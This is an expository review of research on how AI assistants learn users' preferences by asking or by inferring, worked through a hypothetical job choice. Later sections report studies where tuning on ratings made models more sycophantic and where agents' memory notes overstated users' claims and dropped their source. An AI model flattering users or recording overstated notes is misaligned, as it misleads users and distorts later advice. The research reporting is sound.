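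Models also mishandle what they have learned. Tsaknakis and colleagues tested four small models, now well out of date, and found success rates from 32% to 98% depending on the task, the topic and the number of preferences. Two of the most common errors were neglecting a preference the model had already uncovered and applying it only in part. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) built simulated users from real travel queries and preferences. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 83 out of 100 on the tasks that needed conversation and GPT-5.1 scored 71, but the scores measure planning and the use of search tools as well as questioning.

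All these benchmarks give the simulated user a fixed set of preferences to uncover. Even Saracay and colleagues, who argue that people construct preferences, define the right answer as an item that a real customer had already bought or rated highly. The benchmarks don't penalize an agent whose questions would push a real person towards a different choice.

### Whether the answer is worth the question

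Suppose the assistant estimates a 60% chance that Mara prefers B. A wrong recommendation would be a loss of 10 units for her, and a question would be a loss of 1 unit in time and patience. Recommending B without asking has an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4 units.

Suppose the assistant asks, and her answer is right 85% of the time. If she says B, the probability that she prefers B rises to 89%. If she says A, the probability that she prefers A becomes 79%. The assistant should follow her answer either way, and will be wrong 15% of the time. The expected loss falls to 1.5, or 2.5 including the loss from asking the question, so asking is better than not asking.

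| Cost of a wrong recommendation | Reliability of her answer | Expected loss without asking | Expected loss with asking, including the question | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 4 | 2.5 | yes |
| 2 | 85% | 0.8 | 1.3 | no |
| 10 | 65% | 4 | 4.5 | no |
| 10 | 60% | 4 | 5 | no |

In general, let p be the probability that the option the assistant currently favours is right, r the reliability of the answer, L the loss from a mistake and c the burden of the question. When r is higher than p, asking is worthwhile if (r − p) · L > c. With Mara's figures, an answer that is 85% reliable is worth asking for only if L is greater than 4.

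At 60% reliability, an answer of A would only bring the two jobs level. At any reliability between 50% and 60%, B would stay ahead whatever she said, so a question that distorts answers this badly is useless, even if it takes no effort to ask or answer. Two independent answers of A could change the recommendation, but answers given close together are unlikely to be independent.

Information gain doesn't account for this. At 60% reliability, Mara's answer carries about 0.03 bits, although it can't affect what the assistant does. At 85%, it carries 0.38 bits whether the penalty for a mistake is 10 or 2. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, therefore have the model estimate how much each question would improve the final decision, subtract a penalty for asking it, and stop when no question would give a net benefit. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited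 Interaction* (2026) traces the idea of weighing such a penalty to Eric Horvitz's principles for software that shares control with its user, and to earlier work on eliciting utilities. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) derives a related prediction that uncertainty should prompt people to ask questions most when mistakes are serious.

Dong and colleagues tested their rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and shopping. Without any tuning, the rule matched or beat the best fixed number of questions or confidence threshold in 18 of 20 conditions. It fell short in a guessing test when the penalty for each question was high. At the highest penalty, the best policy was to ask nothing, but the rule still asked questions.

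Whether to ask also depends on whether the user can correct a mistake afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that accounts for this and often acts first, letting the user object. On household tasks where corrections were not available, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask, with roughly a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models adapted poorly and asked less as the researchers raised their reasoning effort.

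OpenAI's published rules for its models describe the same tradeoff in words. In the version reproduced in *SpecEval* (2025), when a question is trivial, it may be better for the model to state an assumption that the user can correct, while a wrong guess about a payment may be impossible to undo. For Mara, a cost of 2 might suit a first shortlist she can send back, and a cost of 10 might suit a letter turning down job A. But she can correct a mistake only if she notices it. She would spot a wrong city immediately but might never notice that the shortlist undervalued her evenings.

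The 85% is the weakest number in the calculation because it depends on Mara already preferring one job and reporting that preference with some error. If she forms the preference as she answers, the 85% has to mean something else, such as the chance that she would stand by her choice after six months in the job, which no assistant can look up.

### What people cannot or will not say

Dong and colleagues treat every question as equally burdensome, which they acknowledge is a simplification. A tenth question probably burdens the user more than a first, and a tired user also answers less carefully, so c rises while r falls. Saracay and colleagues capped their agents at 20 questions, based on earlier estimates of how many questions people will tolerate before giving up. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) adjusts a question's information gain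 for the probability that people will answer it, so a long, searching question can be worth less than a short one that most people answer.

People also tend to give answers that make them look good, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. Mara may say she would take B because she thinks a good mother would. Suppose she always says B when she prefers B, but also says B half the time when she prefers A. If she says A, she certainly prefers A, but if she says B, the probability that she prefers B rises only from 60% to 75%. If asking is a tenth as bad as choosing wrongly, it still reduces the expected loss by a quarter, even after counting the burden of the question. But repeating the question won't help if she misreports her preference in the same way each time. The simulated users in these benchmarks have no reputation to protect, so we can't tell from the results how much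 this bias matters.

Some people can't answer because they don't yet know what they think. Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater and let them request examples or an explanation when they were unsure. All 25 asked for help at least once. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. The researchers counted any written preference as a success, so the study doesn't show whether the preference lasted or whether different examples would have produced a different one. An assistant that helps Mara find words for a tradeoff therefore has more influence over it than one that only records her answer.

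Finally, people often answer questions about a choice before they face it. Mara can name a salary for a 38-hour week before she has an offer, just as the participant in the email task could write a rule about addresses before seeing any. Once the offers arrive, the assistant can ask her to fill in an ordinary week under each contract and then choose, but she would still be imagining a job she has never done. When she turned down overtime in her present job, she was deciding about real hours and real pay, although someone still has to work out why she turned it down.

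## Inferring tradeoffs from conversation and behaviour

Suppose the overtime Mara turned down in her present job was an eight-hour Saturday shift at $35 an hour. An assistant that reads about this in a chat can work out which rates of exchange would have made her refusal likely and give those rates a higher probability. Mara doesn't have to answer any questions, but the result depends on what the assistant assumes about how people's wants lead to their actions.

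### Reasoning backwards from a choice

The additive model assumes that Mara always picks the option with the higher score. If an assistant took that literally, one careless choice could rule out her true rate for good. Most methods of inference therefore use a noisy-choice model, in which people usually pick the better option and do so more reliably the better it is. For two jobs, the chance that she chooses B is:

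P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Here Δ is B's advantage in utility, measured in dollars, and σ is the noise scale. If the jobs are equally good, the chance of choosing B is 50%, and it approaches 100% as B's advantage grows. When σ is very small, people almost never pick the worse option, and when it is very large, they choose almost at random. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces the formula to work by the economist Daniel McFadden in 1973, which Rust extended to sequences of decisions in 1987. Machine-learning researchers call the formula softmax.

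Suppose the assistant thinks it equally likely that Mara values a free hour at $40 or at $20. Job B gives her 552 more free hours than job A and $15,000 less pay. At $40 an hour the time is worth $22,080, so B is better by $7,080. At $20 an hour it is worth $11,040, so B is worse by $3,960. With a noise scale of $5,000, she would choose B 80% of the time if her rate is $40 and 31% of the time if it is $20. If she chooses B, the probability that her rate is $40 rises from 50% to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.31), or 72%.

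The answer depends on the noise scale. With a scale of $1,000, the same choice would raise the probability to 98%, and with $20,000 only to 57%. A single choice can't show which scale is right, so the assistant must either observe many of Mara's choices or assume that she is about as consistent as other people.

Researchers also disagree about what the noise is. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust describe, people choose exactly what they want, and the noise stands for reasons they know but the observer doesn't. For example, Mara might like B's office because it is near her daughter's school. Other researchers treat the noise as error. The difference matters because errors tend to cancel out over many choices, while a hidden reason affects her choices in the same way every time it applies.

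The method can work well when people repeatedly make the same kind of choice. Rawat and Rust describe a system that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. Mara, however, may choose between job offers only a few times in her life.

### Choices the assistant has influenced

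The figures of 80% and 31% apply if Mara chooses on her own. Suppose instead that the assistant recommends B, and that she would then accept it 90% of the time if her rate is $40 and 80% of the time if it is $20. Her acceptance raises the probability of the $40 rate to only 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.80), or 53%. Her choice is weak evidence for one rate over the other because she would probably have accepted B at either.

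An assistant that ignores its own influence soon becomes far too confident. Suppose Mara follows eight recommendations like this one. If the assistant treats each acceptance as a choice she made on her own, it will be more than 99.9% sure that her rate is $40. If it allows for its influence, it should be about 72% sure, the same as after one choice it had not influenced. A refusal would be more informative than an acceptance. If she rejected the recommendation and took A, the probability of the $40 rate would fall from 50% to 33%.

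*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives a commercial example of the same mistake. A system shows people manipulative adverts, they buy the products, and the system infers that they really like the products.

To discount the evidence properly, the assistant needs a record of what it told Mara before she chose and an estimate of how strongly such remarks sway people. A note that she "chose B" is not enough. A developer could estimate the effect of recommendations by withholding them from a random group of users. Doing this for every passing remark, such as the one about 69 eight-hour days, would be harder.

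### What behaviour alone cannot separate

Economists use the term "revealed preferences" for preferences they infer from people's choices. Mara refused the Saturday shift, which seems to reveal that she values eight hours of free time at more than $280, but she may have had other reasons for refusing.

| Why she refused | What follows about the value of a free hour | Evidence that would support this explanation |
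|---|---|---|
| She would rather have the time than the money | It is worth more than $35 to her | She also refuses weekday overtime at $35 |
| Nobody can look after her daughter on Saturdays | Almost nothing | She accepts when a relative is visiting |
| She thought the shift paid $25 an hour | It is probably worth more than $25 to her | She changes her mind when she sees the real rate |
| She habitually refuses requests made at short notice | Very little | She accepts when she has a month's notice |

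Conversation can be just as ambiguous. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a user who avoids seafood because of an allergy. In one version the user says so, and in the other the user turns down a platter as "too seafood-heavy for my liking". An assistant that sees only the second could easily mistake the allergy for a matter of taste and offer a dish with a little shrimp in it.

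Further observation can often settle such cases, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that it can't settle them all. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes every bias and bad habit. An observer sees only the actions, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. If Mara loved free time and chose well, she would act exactly as she would if she hated free time and always picked the option that was worst for her. The assistant could not tell which was true even if it knew what she would do in every possible situation.

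Less absurd cases have the same structure. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She would call if she wanted the money and judged her chances by the cards. She would also call if she were attracted to Bob, wanted him to win, and took his confidence as a sign that he would.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help the assistant, because reversing both the wants and the planner produces an explanation about as simple as the original. They also conjecture, with supporting examples, that the explanations people find reasonable are more complicated than some absurd ones, since a reasonable explanation has to specify how strong each bias is.

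People still manage to judge what others want, often in similar ways. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. The noisy-choice model makes one such assumption, that people pick what is better for them more often than not, which rules out the possibility that Mara always picks the worst option. But the model handles systematic mistakes badly. If Mara always underestimates how long a commute will take, every job she accepts will make the assistant more confident in the wrong rate.

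A developer can add assumptions about particular biases, such as impatience. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how behaviour relates to goals from tasks in which the goal is already known, and cites earlier work that measured people's noise scale this way. Suppose Mara wants the cheapest of several identical train tickets. The assistant can see how often she fails to pick it, but would then have to assume that she chooses jobs about as carefully as tickets. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier methods that allow for uncertain or error-prone people also assume that their way of behaving stays fixed. That assumption is doubtful for someone who is still finding out what she wants.

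The assistant could ask Mara which of her past choices she considers mistakes. This is probably the most natural way to fill the gap, but it brings back the problems of asking.

### Values inferred from a month of chat

Much of what people tell an assistant is about their lives, not about choices in which they give something up. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested how well a language model can infer someone's values from such talk. Twenty people chatted with Day, a chatbot built on Claude Sonnet 4 that played the part of a friend. Its instructions did not mention values. On average, participants sent 159 messages over 24 days, about topics such as work, family, games and food.

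The participants also filled in a 57-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory, with three items for each of 19 values. They rated each item from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). A language model then read each person's chats and answered the same questionnaire on that person's behalf.

Averaged over the 19 values, the model's answers matched the participants' exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. If both had answered at random, they would have matched exactly 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time. The rank correlation between the two sets of value scores was about 0.58, which Yun and colleagues call moderate.

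Close answers don't always show that the model had inferred the person's values. For the value of thinking for oneself, the model came within one point 75% of the time, but chance-corrected agreement was only 0.01, where zero means no better than chance. This is probably because most of these participants rated the value highly, so guessing a high number for everyone would often have come within one point. Humility had the highest chance-corrected agreement, at 0.48.

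The model also systematically overstated how much people valued self-direction and understated how much they valued tradition and power. It tended to treat values people hadn't mentioned as unimportant to them. One man rated his country's security and stability 5, and the model gave it 2 because he had never brought it up. Another rated being wealthy 5, and the model gave it 2, partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap kebab.

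The model was especially weak on material wealth, coming within one point only 49% of the time, the lowest figure for any value. Its answers to the three items on wealth also tended to contradict one another. This is a serious weakness for an assistant that has to weigh money against something else. The questionnaire was also an imperfect standard, because some participants realised afterwards that they had misread items. Even accurate ratings would not have shown how much of one value a person would give up for another.

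In another part of the study, AI personas answered five questions as if they were the participant, including one about what the wealthy owe society. Participants rated how much each answer sounded like them, without knowing how the researchers had built the persona. The persona built from chats scored 77%, the one built from the questionnaire 73%, and one with random values 51%. These percentages are average ratings converted from the six-point scale, not the share of answers that were right. The four-point gap is small for 20 people, and the chat-based persona could also imitate a person's way of writing. On the question about wealth, the questionnaire persona scored one point higher.

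Participants also compared two unlabelled charts of their values, and 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on their own questionnaire to the one inferred from their chats. They could then read the model's reason for each of its answers. The man who had rated national security 5 read that he didn't really think about it, and agreed. The study doesn't show whether he learned something about himself or gave up a view he held because the explanation was fluent. Yun and colleagues treat such reactions as evidence of how people perceive the model, not of its accuracy. By the end, 13 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. If an assistant shows Mara its reasons for an inference, she can check them, but they may also persuade her that a wrong inference is right.

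The sample limits what anyone can conclude from these figures. The researchers recruited participants through their own networks, and all were in their twenties and comfortable with technology. An assistant that understates tradition could do more harm among older or more religious users, whom the study barely covers.

### Preferences that depend on context

Mara might want blunt comments on a job application and gentle ones on a letter to her father. If an assistant averages the two preferences, its comments will be too gentle on the application and too blunt on the letter.

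*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a benchmark of 756 simulated conversation histories. In one example, a researcher wants a paper to emphasise classical methods when writing with one colleague and computational methods when writing with another. The user never states the preference outright and reveals it only through feedback on the assistant's drafts. After eight sessions, the model has to infer which preference applies to a new request.

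Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of ten models. About 49% of what it inferred was correct (precision), and it found about 65% of what the user wanted (recall). When Kim and colleagues gave it only the sessions that shared the new request's context, precision rose to 70% and recall to 85%. Other models also improved by roughly 20 to 30 points. All ten models are now well out of date, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current assistants would do.

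The models' errors are more useful than their scores. Kim and colleagues examined 50 of the worst answers from DeepSeek-R1 and found that 86% applied a preference from the wrong context. Llama 3.1 405B more often ignored the history and guessed from the request itself. Nearly all the models wrote suitable replies when told what the user wanted, but they struggled to work out which past behaviour was relevant. An assistant could make the same mistake by using Mara's refusal of a Saturday shift to predict whether she would work late on a Tuesday.

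In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of expressing a preference, from a plain statement to hints spread over several accounts of an experience. Models performed worse as the preference became less explicit and as the history grew longer. They also found that multiple-choice tests can overstate a model's ability, since it may pick the right option because it looks different from the others. When models had to accept or reject a single option, their scores were usually lower and closer to chance.

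### Preferences that have changed

Older models often failed because they did not use what the user had told them. In one test by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o respected a stated preference in 7% of restaurant recommendations after ten turns of unrelated conversation. Adding one sentence reminding it to consider the user's preferences raised this to 98%. A reminder helps less when the user's preferences have changed and the user hasn't said so.

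*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests that situation with 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation. One user likes to explore ideas through Socratic questioning, then becomes a chief executive and prefers direct advice. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. The model has to pick the reply that suits her current preference from five options, including one that suits her old preference.

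The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, which was possible because the researchers had kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history. When they answered wrongly, all 25 slightly favoured the outdated preference, which made up 29% of their wrong answers on average, compared with the 25% expected from evenly spread errors. The models were only 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so most of the difficulty did not come from the change.

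The more informative experiment asked two newer models 200 questions about changed preferences. Given only the relevant conversations, GPT-6 Astra answered 27% correctly and Gemini 4 Argon 58%, no better than with the full six months. When the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the change, accuracy rose by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. Automatically searching the history for relevant passages did not help the models tested either, because the user never mentions the changed preference in the conversation about the new job that changed it.

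People do better at this kind of inference. Three annotators saw the earlier preference and the conversation about the life event, and a majority picked the intended new preference in 87% of 60 questions.

In real life, the assistant also has to decide whether anything has changed. For the same project, the researchers surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks about experiences they had planned and six preferences that each experience might affect. Of 470 experiences that went ahead, 17.5% were followed by large shifts in two to five of the six preferences. Some of those shifts may only reflect people using a rating scale inconsistently. If Mara mentions that her father has moved in with her, the assistant has good reason to ask whether her evenings are worth more to her now, but not enough to assume they are.

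## Experiments that compare asking with inferring

Most of the benchmarks described so far used simulated users, and few of the studies compared asking with inferring in the same people. Two large experiments with real people come closer to that comparison. In one, participants judged models that had learned about them in different ways. In the other, participants took advice from a model for five days. Neither experiment measured how much of one value a person would give up for another, so both provide only indirect evidence about a case like Mara's.

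### Four models, judged blind

In late 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries took part in the PRISM project. They described how they wanted an AI model to behave, chatted with the models of the time and rated the replies. About two years later, 530 of them returned for a follow-up study, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They were born in 52 countries and lived in 32. Each talked to four models side by side, without knowing which was which, about a subject of their choice, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing.

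The base model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The second was the same model tuned on everyone's pooled 2023 ratings. The third was also tuned on those ratings, but it learned ten "soft tokens" for each person, a kind of embedding that the model receives before the conversation. The fourth was an untuned Llama, either small or larger, with a written profile of the person in its instructions. Some profiles gave only demographic details such as age and employment, while others added GPT-4o's summary of the person's own description, conversations and ratings.

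The tuning method, direct preference optimisation, works on pairs of replies in which a person preferred one to the other. It uses the noisy-choice formula from Mara's choice between jobs, but replaces one job's advantage over the other with how much tuning has raised the log-probability of the preferred reply relative to the other reply. It also replaces the noise scale with a setting that controls how far the model moves from its original behaviour. Training adjusts the model so that the formula gives a high probability to the preferences people expressed. The formula has no term for the reasons behind those preferences, so a reply that someone preferred because it was accurate counts the same as one they preferred because it flattered them.

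| Model | Share of trials in which people liked its first reply best | Rating out of 100, compared with the base model | Hypothetical weekly price, compared with the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on pooled ratings, with soft tokens for the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Base model | 22.0% | – | – |
| Untuned, with a written profile | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

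Tuning on ratings clearly beat prompting with a profile, which did worse than no personalisation. Adding the summary to the demographic details made no clear difference to the ratings. These results don't show that asking works better than inferring, because the fuller profiles also drew on people's ratings and on what they had said they wanted, and the models differed in how they used the information as well as in what information they had.

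Length explains much of the gap. First replies averaged 262 characters from the models with a profile, 306 from the base model and 355 from the tuned models, and each extra 100 characters raised the odds that people would choose a reply by 57%. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, people chose the models with a profile about as often as the base model but still rated them two points lower. The tuned models kept a lead of about three points. The prompts were also not optimised, and commercial assistants run on far stronger models, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well ChatGPT or Claude would use a written note about Mara.

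### How little the individual added

The tuned model tailored to the individual was rated only 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the one tuned on pooled ratings. When participants ranked the four models after talking to them, the two tuned models did not differ significantly in rank.

This could be because most people want much the same things from a reply, or because a few conversations reveal too little about anyone. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed the original ratings of 1,396 PRISM participants and found support for the second explanation. People differed in stable ways, for example in how much they rewarded long answers, but a median of six conversations each was too few to estimate those differences well. Information about the individual improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people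 in general improved them by 1.11.

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), which tested a personalised assistant with 34 people, argues that learning from a population can identify the dimensions on which preferences vary but can't fully determine what each user wants on each dimension. An assistant could learn from thousands of job seekers' data that people trade pay for free time, and roughly at what rates, but it would still have to learn Mara's own rate from her.

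Participants in the blind test were poor judges of whether a model knew anything about them. They rated the model tuned on pooled ratings, which had no information about them, as more likely to know their preferences than the models that had their profile. The reply they picked as most personalised was also the one they liked best in 79.4% of trials. If Mara tells an assistant that it understands her, she may only mean that she likes its answers.

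### What people rewarded

Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the conversations for several traits on a scale from 1 to 10. The tuned models scored higher than the untuned ones by 0.50 for sycophancy, 0.63 for relationship-seeking (behaving like a friend rather than a tool), and 0.46 for specific, tailored content. These shifts are modest, and even the individually tuned model averaged only about 3 for sycophancy.

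People rewarded all three traits. Among conversations of similar length, those with more sycophantic replies received higher ratings, though specific content was about twice as strongly associated with higher ratings. The researchers did not vary sycophancy on its own, so the ratings can't prove that flattery caused the approval. But the training method would be expected to produce this pattern if people had also liked flattery in 2023.

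People can also rate replies more highly for qualities they never say they want. Chen and colleagues' reanalysis compared participants' ratings with the importance they had said they placed on seven attributes, such as factuality and creativity. Features the survey had not mentioned, including length, formatting and the language of refusals, were linked to the ratings at least as strongly as text-based measures of the seven attributes. Specific requests were more informative than general priorities. People who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback did give length less weight when rating replies.

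The same experiment gives reason to doubt benchmarks that rely on simulated users. GPT-4o played each participant, using their demographics and written descriptions, and reproduced the overall order of the four models. But when it held its own conversations, it picked the same favourite as the real person in only 32% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time. The simulated users were also much more flattering than real people, who almost never praised the model or sought its approval. An assistant that does well with simulated users may therefore have learned to question people who are far more agreeable than Mara.

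### Behaviour and old answers

Kirk and colleagues also recorded which model each person wrote to first after the opening replies, and how many messages and characters they sent to each. The favourite inferred from these signals matched the one from people's stated judgments only about 30–39% of the time. The stated judgments agreed with one another much more often, with ratings and price offers, for example, matching in 72% of cases.

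This is good evidence against inferring preference from attention. A person may write more to a model because its answer was confusing or because they want to argue with it. But the signals were especially weak here because participants had been told to talk to every model long enough to form an opinion, and they sent each one only about three messages. The experiment also did not test how informative a choice is when it means giving up real money, as Mara does when she refuses a Saturday shift.

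The researchers also showed 530 participants the descriptions they had written in 2023 and asked whether these still represented their preferences. 92% agreed or strongly agreed. Some of that agreement probably reflects stable preferences, but showing people their old answer also encourages them to endorse it, because the words are their own, agreeing is easy, and they see the old answer before they have thought about a new one. The descriptions were also mostly about qualities such as honesty and lack of bias, which few people would reject.

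When the researchers then invited changes, 46.8% of participants edited their description, by 121 characters on average. Some edits only tidied the wording, while others softened, removed or replaced a rule. It would have been a stronger test to ask people to write a new description before they saw the old one. Similarly, an assistant that shows Mara a note saying she puts time ahead of money and asks whether it is still true would test the note better by asking for her priorities first.

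### Which methods people accept

At the end of the experiment, participants rated six ways of personalising an AI model on usefulness, comfort and how much control they would keep. Kirk and colleagues averaged the three ratings into an acceptability score. They called the first two methods in the table active and the other four passive.

| Method | What the model would learn from | Acceptability out of 100 |
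|---|---|---|
| Stated preferences | Instructions the user writes | 76 |
| Ratings | The user's ratings or rankings of its answers | 73 |
| Chat history | All the user's past conversations | 64 |
| Demographics | Age, gender, education and similar details | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics | Mood, personality or mental health | 50 |
| Physical reactions | Facial expressions and eye movements, through a camera | 36 |

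Active methods averaged 74.2 and passive ones 52.5, but psychological profiling and the camera lower the passive average, so the gap overstates the objection to learning from conversation. Chat history scored only 12 points below stated preferences. The difference was about 6 points on usefulness, 15 on control and 14 on comfort, so people seemed to think chat history would work fairly well but to dislike having less control.

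These respondents were reacting to one-sentence descriptions, and had just spent most of an hour rating AI models for pay. What users accept in practice also depends on what they know about. Of the 20 participants in *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of software development, 15 knew that ChatGPT could carry information between conversations, but only 12 were familiar with features such as Memory or Temporary Chat. Participants disagreed about whether personalisation helped. One said that, now they were aware of it, they would disable memory or use temporary chats for some tasks.

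### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to a model that remembers them or has been briefed about them. The Google DeepMind researchers analysed data from 992 people who talked to a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One day's task was to describe what they valued in a healthy relationship, and another's was to plan a difficult conversation.

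The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. In the memory group, the model received a summary of the person's earlier sessions. In the survey group, it received a summary of the person's answers to a long questionnaire about personality, politics, life events, hobbies and values, which everyone had filled in beforehand. In the control group, it received neither. The researchers told both personalised models to use relevant details without revealing that they had them. Participants rated both models as much more personalised than the control.

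The researchers registered five main questions before collecting the data, and found mostly null results. Neither form of personalisation made people feel closer to the model, report more intimate conversations, become more comfortable asking an AI for advice, or regret what they had shared. Nor did it make them accept more of the impossible suggestions an assistant offered in a test of creative uses for a paperclip. Closeness grew over the five days, but at a similar rate in all three groups, so repeated use mattered more than personalisation.

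The null results don't rule out small effects. The researchers had planned for 380 people in each group, enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, but ended with about 330. Five days is also short, since a commercial assistant accumulates notes over months. The trial did not measure sycophancy, which other experiments have linked to memory.

Some differences appeared in exploratory analyses, which the researchers had not preregistered and did not correct for the number of tests. These differences still need to be confirmed. In the paperclip test, people in the memory group accepted on average about half a suggestion more than the control group, out of ten plausible suggestions. This is little evidence of overreliance, since the suggestions were good.

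The memory group's disclosures also grew faster. Gemini counted the opinions, feelings, experiences and facts that people shared about themselves, and the average was 3.34 in the memory group and 3.04 in the control group. This difference narrowly missed significance after correction for comparing the three groups. If it is real, a model with memory leads people to share, without noticing, more information from which it could infer their values.

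After the trial, the survey group was more comfortable than the control group about asking human experts for advice. Comfort with advice was one of the registered outcomes, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests. But the statistical model departed from the registered plan, and the difference did not appear in the memory group, so the result needs replication.

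People in both personalised groups also said after the first session that they were less likely to act on the model's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model that seems to know someone too soon may feel intrusive. That can't explain the memory group's answers, because on the first day its model had nothing to remember. The researchers note that the personalised models had different instructions from the control, which may be the cause and could also have affected the later differences.

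The trial did not measure how accurately either model understood anyone's values. The models were instructed to use what people had said and not to speculate beyond it, so the experiment compared two sources of stated information more than asking with inferring. It did collect the data for an accuracy test. Everyone had rated the importance of ten values from Schwartz's theory, and the memory group had then spent five days discussing what mattered to them. Someone could ask a model to predict the ratings from those conversations, as Yun, Su and Wang did with 20 people, and check its predictions for several hundred people.

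### Asking for approval and asking about tradeoffs

People prefer an assistant to learn from what they deliberately tell it. They found ratings almost as acceptable as written instructions, but tuning on ratings made the models more sycophantic. So asking people is not enough to prevent sycophancy, and what they are asked about also matters.

Suppose Mara gets two replies about her job offers. One praises her as a devoted mother and says that job B is obviously right for her. The other points out that her answers imply different values for a free hour, and that at B's salary, the better job depends on which value is used. If she gives the first reply five stars and the second three, she has told the assistant which reply she enjoyed more. An assistant that treats the stars as evidence about her weights will conclude that she values free time highly, and will also learn to praise her.

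A question about the jobs avoids part of this problem because it doesn't ask her to rate the assistant. Her answer can still depend on the wording, or on what she thinks a good mother would say. But it is at least about pay and hours, and she can contradict it later without taking back a compliment to the assistant.

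## How memory hardens a guess and turns it into agreement

Mara can correct an old answer more easily if the assistant still has it roughly as she gave it. But most assistants read short notes before they reply instead of rereading past conversations in full. A note such as "user values free time over career" doesn't show whether Mara ever said so.

### From a remark to a rule

Suppose Mara asks the assistant at eleven at night to tidy a quarterly report, and adds, "I'm sick of late nights this month." The assistant replies that right now her free time seems to matter more to her than her career, and she writes back, "ha, maybe". Seven months later, she asks whether she should apply for a promotion.

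Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, describe the process that links two such conversations in three steps:

M = Extract(D)

R = Retrieve(q, M)

y = G(q, R)

A language model extracts short statements from D, the record of past conversations, and the system stores them as a set of notes, M, often merging them with older ones. When a new request q arrives, the system retrieves the notes R that seem related to it, usually because their meaning is similar, and adds them to the text that the model G reads. G then writes the answer y without access to D, so it lacks whatever the extraction step left out.

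Mara's remark might pass through these steps as follows. The wording is invented.

| Step | Text | What it has lost |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | "I'm sick of late nights this month" | – |
| Extraction | User is sick of working late | Time: she was talking about one month |
| Storage | User prefers not to work evenings | Context: she had a quarterly report to finish |
| Merging with older notes | User values free time over career | Strength: she was grumbling, not ranking her values. Who said it: the assistant brought up her career |
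| Retrieval and insertion | The same sentence, placed above her question about the promotion | Nothing more, but the model now reads it as background |

These losses can greatly change an estimate of Mara's weights. Suppose the assistant thinks a free hour is equally likely to be worth $40 or $20 to her. Almost anyone might complain about late nights in a busy month, so say there is a 60% chance she would do so at the higher rate and a 50% chance at the lower. Her remark then raises the probability of the $40 rate from 50% to 55%. But if the assistant reads the final note as a ranking she had thought about, which she would give 60% of the time at the $40 rate and 10% of the time at the $20 rate, the probability rises from 50% to 86%.

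Any summary leaves something out, and the note "Prefers not to work evenings" leaves out how much evidence supports it. The note would be fair for someone who had complained about evening work every month for a year, but it would look the same if it were a guess.

### What agents write down

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, measured how often agents make edits like these. They ran sixteen models in two open-source agent programs that write their own notes, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In each of 1,600 tasks, a scripted user made a questionable claim in a five-message chat. The researchers then wiped the conversation and opened a new chat with three neutral questions, so the claim could reach the new chat only through the agent's notes. In one task, the user insisted that throwing things away is never the right way to deal with a cluttered room. The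 agent saved this as the user's preferred method. When the user later asked for a decluttering guide for clients, the agent wrote that they should catalogue every item.

In 38.8% of runs, the notes recorded the claim as a stable preference, a background fact or a reusable procedure, giving it more authority than the user had given it. Mao and colleagues call this status promotion. In 25.0% of runs, the notes omitted the claim's source or the user's uncertainty about it (attribution removal). Both errors were about twice as common when the agent had agreed during the chat to remember or apply the claim. An assistant that humours Mara may therefore be more likely to write an overstated note about her.

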